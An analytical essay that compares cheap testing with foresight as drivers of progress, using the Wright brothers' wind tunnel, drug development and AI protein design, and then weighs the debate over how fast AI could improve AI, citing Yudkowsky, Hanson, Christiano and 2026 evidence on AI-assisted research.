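A designer who accepts worse versions on the way to a better one has to pay to test each of them. In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers found a much cheaper way to test wings.

### The wind tunnel in the bicycle shop

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, built one full-size glider a year in 1900 and 1901 and took each to the coast of North Carolina to fly it. The 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. They had relied on tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, but they couldn't tell from the flights whether the fault was in the tables, the wing or another part of the calculation.

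Back in Dayton, the brothers fixed a small model wing and a flat plate to a wheel on the front of a bicycle and pedalled through the streets to make a wind. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* explains that the drag on the plate should have balanced the lift of the wing at an angle the brothers could predict from Lilienthal's data. The lift was again too low, but they couldn't control the conditions well, so they built a wind tunnel. They cut and hammered small wings out of sheet steel and measured lift and drag with two home-made balances.

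*The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that the Wright brothers tried over 200 shapes and studied about 45 of them closely. NASA puts the number at 100 to 200 models, tested between September and December. At one glider a year, testing even 100 shapes would have taken a century, so the tunnel let the brothers test wings several hundred times faster.

Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, an eighteenth-century figure for air pressure that everyone used in the lift formula and that was about 50% too high. The Wright brothers also learned that long, narrow wings worked better than the short, squarish ones on their 1901 glider (the Franklin Institute's *Airfoil Collection* has some of their wing models). They made the wings of their 1902 glider about twice as slender, and it flew more than 600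 feet.

The tunnel could not replace every flight. The 1902 glider sometimes slid sideways out of a turn and hit the sand, and the brothers needed many glides to find out why and fix it with a movable tail. Small, slow tunnels could also mislead designers, because thin wings outperform thick ones on a model a few inches long but often not on a full-size aircraft. Most designers kept using thin wings until the First World War, when German engineers tested thick ones in a larger, faster tunnel.

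### A good test against many candidates

Animal breeders have a formula for how much a herd improves when they breed from the best animals. It also works for a designer who tests several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score:

expected gain per round = *r* × *σ* × *m*

Here *r* is the correlation between the test score and true performance, which researchers call the test's predictive validity. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. The standard deviation among the candidates is *σ*, and *m* is how many standard deviations above average we expect the best of *n* candidates to be. Luck usually contributes to a high score, so the winner's true performance is only *r* times as far above average as its score.

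If performance and scores follow bell curves, the gains in standard deviations are:

| Candidates tested | *m* | Gain with *r* = 0.3 | Gain with *r* = 0.6 | Gain with *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

Testing ten candidates with a validity of 0.6 gives a gain of 0.92, while testing a thousand with a validity of 0.3 gives 0.97. Doubling the validity therefore helps almost as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. It helps even more in a larger search. A designer with the worse test would need about two million candidates to match the gain from 100 candidates on the better test.

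The gain per year also depends on how many rounds fit into a year. The formula measures gains relative to the average candidate, so a designer who proposes better candidates starts from a higher average before any test.

The test in natural selection always measures fitness, because fitness means leaving offspring. But the number of offspring any one individual leaves is mostly luck. Suppose half of a population carries a variant with a 3% advantage, and the number of offspring otherwise follows a Poisson distribution. The correlation between having the variant and the number of offspring is only about 0.015. The variant can still spread because selection averages over thousands of lives.

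### Where checking is cheap

Making the first working copy of an advanced computer chip takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars. Chip designers therefore simulate their circuits first, using equations that engineers have checked against millions of real transistors. Simulation can still miss a fault. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium found that it got some divisions slightly wrong, because a few entries were missing from a table in the chip. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, and chip makers began to rely more on mathematical proofs to check their arithmetic circuits, since a proof covers every pair of numbers.

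In software, developers can often test the real product itself. A clear recent example is decompilation, in which people reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program. In "matching" decompilation, the goal is source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original, which a computer can check in seconds without error.

Even so, decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI models such as GPT-6 Astra have sped this up so much that the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracks decompilation projects, decided in October to close it. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up.

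The administrator still thought that AI needed guidance and code reviews to do the work well. People were also using it to rush out versions of games for other machines, many of them barely functional. The administrator complained that some people only wanted to raise the percentage of a game that matched. A byte comparison is a perfect test of matching, but it can't show other things people want from decompilation, such as whether a game runs smoothly on a new machine or whether a person can read the reconstructed code.

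### Evolution with a language model making the changes

Some AI systems combine automatic testing with a search that resembles natural selection. One is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a working program and a way of scoring it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far, along with their scores, and suggests changes. The system runs and scores each new program, then adds the promising ones to a collection that supplies the model's next examples. The system also keeps some variety in the collection, so that the search is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre program that no small change improves.

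AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It also improved the program that assigns jobs to Google's computers, which freed about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. In both cases, a computer could score the candidate solutions. DeepMind said the system's main limitation is that it needs an automatic test, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand.

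Better suggestions also reduced the number of tests. DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, typically needed millions of suggestions from a smaller language model, and each program had to run within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of suggestions, so each test could take hours. In September 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, which set a record for packing 26 circles into a square after about 150 trials. These systems worked on different problems, so the numbers don't measure a speed-up. But DeepMind also compared versions of AlphaEvolve on the same problems, removing one part at a time. It did worse with only a small language model or when it could not build on its earlier programs, so both good suggestions and repeated selection contributed to its results.

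### Why new drugs became more expensive

A drug company usually tests a compound on isolated proteins or cells, then on animals, and then in three rounds of trials with patients, which can take most of a decade. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold over 60 years. This decline is nicknamed "Eroom's law", which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Research tools improved greatly over the same period. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell writes that some became cheaper about as fast as computer chips did, and that DNA sequencing did so even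 faster.

Several things contributed to the decline. A new drug has to compete with all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap, and regulators demand more evidence than they did in 1950. Scannell and Bosley (2016) add in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that companies became able to screen far more compounds, but the cells and animals they used in early tests may have become worse at predicting what would help patients.

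They calculated that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in a test's correlation with results in patients can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many compounds a company can screen. The simple formula gives a similar answer. If the validity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a company that screened 1,000 compounds would need to screen more than 20,000 to get the same gain.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest that validity might fall because a disease model that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, after which companies have little reason to keep using the model. Rats with high blood pressure, for example, respond to many of the same drugs as people do, and doctors now have plenty of cheap drugs for high blood pressure. The diseases that still lack good treatments, such as Alzheimer's, are disproportionately those with poor models. This hypothesis is hard to test because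 nobody knows a model's validity until many drugs have succeeded or failed in patients.

The decline stopped around 2010. A 2020 analysis that Scannell co-wrote found a modest recovery in output per dollar, and the main US regulator approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 21 in 2010. Part of the recovery came from drugs for rare diseases and cancers, for which companies can often run smaller trials. Better prediction may have helped too. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence had already linked their target to the disease.

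AI has mostly shortened the work before clinical trials. In 2019, the company Insilico Medicine began using AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug against it. It had a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months. In 2025 it published results from a trial of 71 patients. The results were encouraging, but the trial was too small to show that the drug works.

Bacteria sometimes evolve resistance to a drug much faster than people can develop it. Researchers at Eli Lilly discovered the antibiotic daptomycin in the 1980s, but US doctors could not prescribe it until 2003. Within about two years, they were reporting resistant bacteria. Resistance takes far fewer changes than developing a drug, mutations don't have to pass safety tests, and daptomycin wasn't wholly a human design, since a soil bacterium makes it. Still, each bacterial trial uses almost no resources and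 takes less than an hour, while each human trial costs millions of dollars and takes years.

### Proteins designed in two days

Designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target is an early step in making some drugs. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* described a test of whether Claude AI models could do this alone. The models read about each target, ran existing protein-design programs, and ranked 30 designs for the laboratory. This took 24 to 48 hours, compared with the weeks or months a specialist has typically needed for each target.

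Of the 1,320 designs that gave usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Among the designs Claude had ranked first, 49% bound, according to Anthropic's technical report. A random ranking would have given about 27%, and a perfect one would have put a working design first whenever there was one. So the computer models could predict binding, but not well enough to replace laboratory testing. This comparison probably understates how useful the models were, because Claude had already used them to discard many worse designs.

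Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, reported that the results also varied widely by target. For one of the 15 targets, none of the designs bound. The 27% average is therefore a poor guide to how many tests the next target will need.

OpenAI published a similar experiment in November. Its GPT-6.2 model designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and specialised programs supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports signs of binding for all five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that 35 of 322 designs, or 11%, showed such signs (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). It compares this with the 19% that researchers reported when they introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The targets differed, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

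In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote parts of proteins that already bound their targets. The success rate rose to 70% for small antibodies and 66% for pieces of antibodies used as treatments. Models seem to predict much better when they start from something that works, as they did with esmGFP, which came from natural proteins.

The results were more favorable in a computer test called MotifBench, where 44% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 28% for RFdiffusion. However, nobody had yet made those designs in a laboratory. When OpenAI described an earlier protein model, it warned that computer tests of such models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean a model is more useful in practice, so it also tested that model in cells.

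Speeding up design speeds up a full round of design and testing by a smaller factor, because the laboratory work takes as long as before. Suppose a specialist needs six weeks to design a batch of proteins and the laboratory needs three weeks to test it. If AI cuts the design work to two days, design becomes 21 times faster, but the full round falls from 63 days to 23, which is only 2.7 times faster. Pinching (2026) reports in *Carterra supports AI‑designed protein study with HT-SPR platforms* that the bottleneck has moved to laboratory testing. Carterra sells the testing machines and so has an interest in this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

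Money is a constraint too. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) says the company let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026), Horsman guesses that laboratory tests added over $100,000, or about $75 per design. An AI model has since made more than 30 protein programs run about four times as fast, which reduces the cost of computing but not of laboratory tests.

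Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes 211 designs that laboratories tested for binding, which is only the first test. A protein that binds a scorpion's toxin must also neutralise it safely inside a person before a hospital can use it.

### Foresight when tests are expensive

Defenders of the foresight account reasonably reply that foresight should matter most when trials are slow, because it reduces the number needed. If good judgement cuts the trials from 1,000 to 10, it saves about 16 minutes when each trial takes a second and 990 years when each takes a year.

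The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, had to be folded to fit inside a rocket and then unfold far from Earth, where nobody could repair it. NASA counted 344 parts or steps whose failure could have ruined the mission. The telescope launched in December 2021 and unfolded correctly the first time. No blind search could have done this by launching telescopes until one worked.

But the engineers had tested almost everything on the ground first, and the tests found faults they had not predicted. The sunshield tore during practice unfolding, and screws came loose when they exposed it to sound as loud as a launch. The project took over 20 years and cost about $10 billion. The engineers could do without a full trial because they understood the physics and could test the parts separately. Drug designers understand the body much less well and are much less able to test its parts separately. For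 example, they can't remove a patient's liver to see how the rest of the body responds.

The weakness in this reply is that saving trials requires a model that predicts well, and people usually build and check such models with data from earlier trials. Where trials are expensive, there is less data, so reliable models are hardest to build where people need them most, unless the models can rest on well-tested general laws, as they did for the telescope.

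The two explanations also overlap. When an engineer rejects a design on paper, the calculation is both foresight and a cheap test, one of Campbell's substitutes for a trial. To separate the explanations, we need cases where either the designers or the test changed while the other stayed roughly the same.

When the Wright brothers began using a wind tunnel, almost nothing changed except how they tested wings. In the same workshop, they went from testing one wing a year to at least a hundred in a few months, without becoming hundreds of times better at thinking ahead. But they chose the models carefully. NASA describes three flat plates with the same area, one square, one four times as long as it was wide and one six times, so any difference in lift had to come from the proportions. They would have learned much less from the same number of tests on randomly bent pieces of steel.

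Volunteers working on decompilation had been able to test their code by comparing bytes for years. They also had a program that rearranged code at random until it matched, which helped with small leftover differences but could not rebuild a game. With the same test, the work sped up greatly only when AI models began to propose better code, so a quick, perfect test was not enough for fast progress. Those better proposals may come from knowledge of many other people's code rather than from planning ahead, and the models could also build on projects that volunteers had already started, so the cultural account explains some of the speedup.

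In protein design, Claude and humans can be roughly compared using the same kind of laboratory test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* that 40% of Claude's designs for one target bound to it, against 3.7% of those by human entrants in a competition. That is about 2.5 tests per success instead of 27. Claude had a large computing budget and a long prompt full of experts' advice, and the entrants probably varied a great deal in skill, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure foresight alone. Still, it shows that better proposals can reduce the number of expensive tests needed.

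Nobody has shown that this reduction carries over to human trials. If those trials needed only a tenth as many candidates, the foresight account would have its best evidence yet, because each trial is so slow. Drug developers would need years of trial results to find out.

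## What the comparison implies for AI that improves AI

AI researchers, unlike drug developers, can test nearly all of their ideas on computers. An AI system that was good at research could do the same. If it then built better AI researchers, progress might keep speeding itself up, as Good suggested in 1965. The argument that leads from natural selection to this conclusion has five steps:

1. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human minds.
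2. Human minds design things much faster than selection does.
3. People can build AI that designs better or faster than they do, including when the thing it designs is AI.
4. Each improvement in AI leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going.
5. Each round is short enough for all this to take years rather than centuries.

History supports the first two steps, though the size of design's lead depends on what we measure. History also gives the third step some support. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution, a mindless process, produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. His argument bears much more on whether AI can reach the human level than on how far beyond it AI can go.

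History has no example of the fourth step. Selection produced human brains, and people then used them to improve almost everything except the brains themselves. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his 2013 paper that people benefited from farming, science and computers but could not use those gains to get larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make such changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. But if this process would have no precedent, we can't use past growth to estimate how steep it would be.

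### How much improvement one improvement brings

Yudkowsky's paper is mostly about the fourth step. He calls the unknown quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it applies the ability it already has to improving itself. He borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement follows from one unit of improvement.

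If *k* stays at 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of ½, then ¼, and so on, and the total never passes 2. At 0.9, the total never passes 10. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows without limit. At 1.1, the fiftieth round adds about 100 times as much as the first, and at 2, the eleventh adds about 1,000 times as much.

Yudkowsky describes a possible future for each range. With *k* below 1, the process fizzles. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement in performance, so an AI that puts in *w* units of work might gain only log(*w*). With logarithms to base 2, a million units of work would yield a gain of about 20. If the AI added that 20 to the million for the next round, its gain would rise by only 0.00003.

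If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is far above 1, an AI quickly makes itself much more intelligent, for instance by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

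Chalmers expressed the condition as a "proportionality thesis": for some class of systems, making a designer more intelligent by a certain amount makes the systems it can design more intelligent by the same amount. If every 10% gain allows another 10% gain, intelligence doubles about every seven rounds. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. The thesis is hard to test because nobody has a scale on which "10% more intelligent" has a clear meaning.

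Even an exact value of *k* would leave the fifth step open, because the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, with *k* at 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them appeared late and lengthened the average round. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

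### Why a large lead over evolution does not reveal *k*

Suppose human designers are a million times faster than natural selection. That ratio compares two very different processes, whereas *k* depends on how much better a slightly improved designer is at making the next one. A loop with *k* = 0.5 ends with twice its initial gain whether each round takes a year or half a minute, so a millionfold speedup only makes it stop sooner.

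Yudkowsky therefore also looks for evidence about whether each further gain in intelligence gets harder. He points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *Australopithecus* had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* 900 about 1.9 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 1,350 about 300,000 years ago. Brains grew at about 0.30 darwins over the first interval and 0.25 over the second, which is only a slight slowdown. Yudkowsky thinks the gains in ability were substantial too.

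He calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified", and the record can be read in other ways. Selection for intelligence may have strengthened once our ancestors could apply it to tools and language, in which case later gains could have been harder to achieve without taking longer. Brain size is also a crude measure of ability. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and human brains have not grown noticeably in the past 100,000 years. Childbirth and the brain's energy use may have limited its size, and neither would limit an AI in the same way.

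The record also shows how hard the steps were for natural selection, and engineers might find the same steps harder. Yudkowsky's answer draws on the claim that engineers generally need less effort than evolution to get the same result. If so, their curve on a graph of difficulty against intelligence lies below evolution's. He thinks that if evolution's curve doesn't rise steeply, the engineers' curve probably doesn't either.

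But the engineers' curve could be lower than evolution's and still be steeper. Suppose three successive levels of intelligence take evolution 100, 110 and 120 units of effort, and take engineers 1, 10 and 100. The engineers need less effort at every level, but each level takes them ten times as much as the one before. To rule this out, we would need some reason to think the two curves have similar shapes, such as evidence that the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the method of search. Evolution's curve also ends at human intelligence, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin. Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem, and asks people on each side to write down the curves they assume so that historical evidence can be used to rule some of them out.

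Research on computer chips gives more direct evidence about returns. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Chip density had doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling required roughly 14% more research than the last. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling might have supplied up to 100% more research while only 14% more was needed, and progress would have accelerated sharply. This favours a high *k*, with two large reservations. A thousand researchers working at once rarely achieve a thousand times as much as one, and chip designers would still have had to wait for factories to make the chips.

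### What made humans take off

Some critics accept that humans changed the world very quickly but think this is a poor guide to AI. Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, argues that growth comes mostly from content, meaning the vast number of separate facts, tools and methods that people share and trade. He thinks better architecture, or the general design of a mind, contributes less. He therefore expects that no single AI project will be able to get far ahead of the others, because most of what it needs will come from everyone else.

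Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees living among people don't acquire that content, so the design of the human brain must matter a lot. Modern AI offers some evidence for both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Millions of people wrote that data, as Hanson might have expected. But the training process is simple and general, and a few companies run the best versions of it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

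Paul Christiano objected in 2018 on different grounds, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees' ancestors for the ability to do science or develop technology. When that ability became useful to our own ancestors, it may have improved quickly because selection had not acted on it before. AI developers do want systems that are good at technology, so they should make the easy improvements early, and progress should be smoother.

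This argument is persuasive where developers train directly for what they want. But in pretraining they mostly train models to predict text, and other abilities come as by-products. When OpenAI published a graph of how well its models predict text, Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point (in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). New abilities can therefore still surprise developers, though developers can test for a new ability and start training for it within months.

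Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that humans took off because culture let them pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. Other animals also learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Developers already train AI on accumulated human knowledge, so Pope expects no similar jump in AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes, for example if AI contributes to AI research.

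AI may have a smaller bottleneck of this kind. A model usually keeps little of what it works out on a job unless somebody records it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026) that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. If thousands of copies could pool what they learned each day, AI might make a jump like the one humans made, though probably a smaller one, since it already starts with what humans have written down.

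### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

This history doesn't settle the value of *k*, but by late 2026 there was some direct evidence about AI doing AI research. Anthropic's staff wrote the code for the first Claude models themselves. By 2025 and 2026, coding agents could write and edit whole files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the resulting engineering speed-up at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic.

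As with protein design, the whole project speeds up by less than the engineering does, because training runs take as long as before. If engineering takes half of a project's time, engineers who work 1.6 times as fast shorten the project by about a fifth.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

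Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help a great deal without speeding up overall progress if research is getting harder at the same time, as it did for chips. The situation may also have changed in those weeks, but an interview is weaker evidence of that than a measured trend would be.

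OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, this means the models' uncertainty, expressed as a number of equally likely options, fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

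An intelligence explosion might begin like this, but so might an ordinary recovery from a slow period in pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that, though OpenAI admits that its test data were limited.

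Broader measures have not shown the same break. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's explanation as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

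Earlier accelerations in AI progress also have a possible explanation other than AI helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that helped with research. But if each company sped up once, by about the same amount, Anthropic's speedup may have come from adopting the same kind of training later.

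### Cheap checks and scarce computing power

AI's contribution has been clearest where a computer can check the result with little computation. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a case of AI improving its successor, but it also shows how small the return can be, since cutting a model's training time by 1% doesn't make it better at finding the next speedup.

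Other parts of AI research are much harder to check. These costs are rough:

| Part of the work | How researchers check it | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing or speeding up a program | Run it | Seconds or minutes |
| Adjusting a training method | Train a small model | Hours or days on a few chips |
| Confirming that the method works at full scale | Train a large model | Weeks or months on thousands of chips |
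| Choosing which problem to work on | See what comes of it | Months or years, with no agreed score |

A company with 10²⁶ operations to use on experiments could run a million tests of 10²⁰ operations each, or ten tests of 10²⁵. AI agents can design and analyse the million small tests without tiring. But if a method's value changes with the size of the training run, the small tests will mislead them, and the company will have enough compute to check only a few ideas at full scale.

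AI's progress may also have sped up less on tasks that allow few trials. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

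Like foresight, good judgement about which experiments to run matters most when each experiment uses a lot of resources. Researchers can already make some such predictions. Kaplan notes that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An AI that could predict which half of the large experiments would fail would let a company learn twice as much from the same chips. If AI learns to make these predictions, *k* could rise quickly. If it only gets better at running small tests, more and more promising ideas will be waiting to be tested on the same large computers.

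### What each side expects next

Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated AI research, describe a split among observers. Some see companies' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. The positions in the older debate lead to more specific expectations:

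- If Yudkowsky is right, returns will stay high as people do less of the research. Progress should accelerate even at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing, and one company might pull far ahead within months.
- Hanson's view implies that companies will keep learning from one another, so no lab should stay far ahead for long. Growth could still become extremely fast, since he has predicted that an economy with AI workers might double every month to every year.
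- Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The first of those doublings would mean growth of about 19% a year, so the change should be obvious in economic statistics before the fastest phase begins.
- Pope's argument predicts that new abilities will mostly follow what developers train models to do, without a sudden human-style leap during training. A speed-up from AI doing research would not contradict it.
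- Campbell's followers have not, as a group, forecast AI progress. Their account suggests that it will be fastest where tests are automatic and will slow when researchers run short of computing power for trials, however clever the models are.
- The experiments on evolvability suggest that AI systems can learn which changes are worth trying, with large gains on familiar kinds of problem and small ones on problems unlike any they have met.

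These expectations overlap, and evidence from the next few years may not clearly favor one. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, an account of a Google DeepMind report, describes growth that keeps accelerating and growth that levels off when experiments or chip factories can't keep up. The two can look the same early on. A company could learn more by holding the computing power for its experiments constant while AI takes over more of the research. If progress still sped up, better researchers would be making up for the limited experiments.

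Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI-driven breakthroughs in training could come as early as 2027. Axios reports that the company's target for a "true automated AI researcher" is March 2028.
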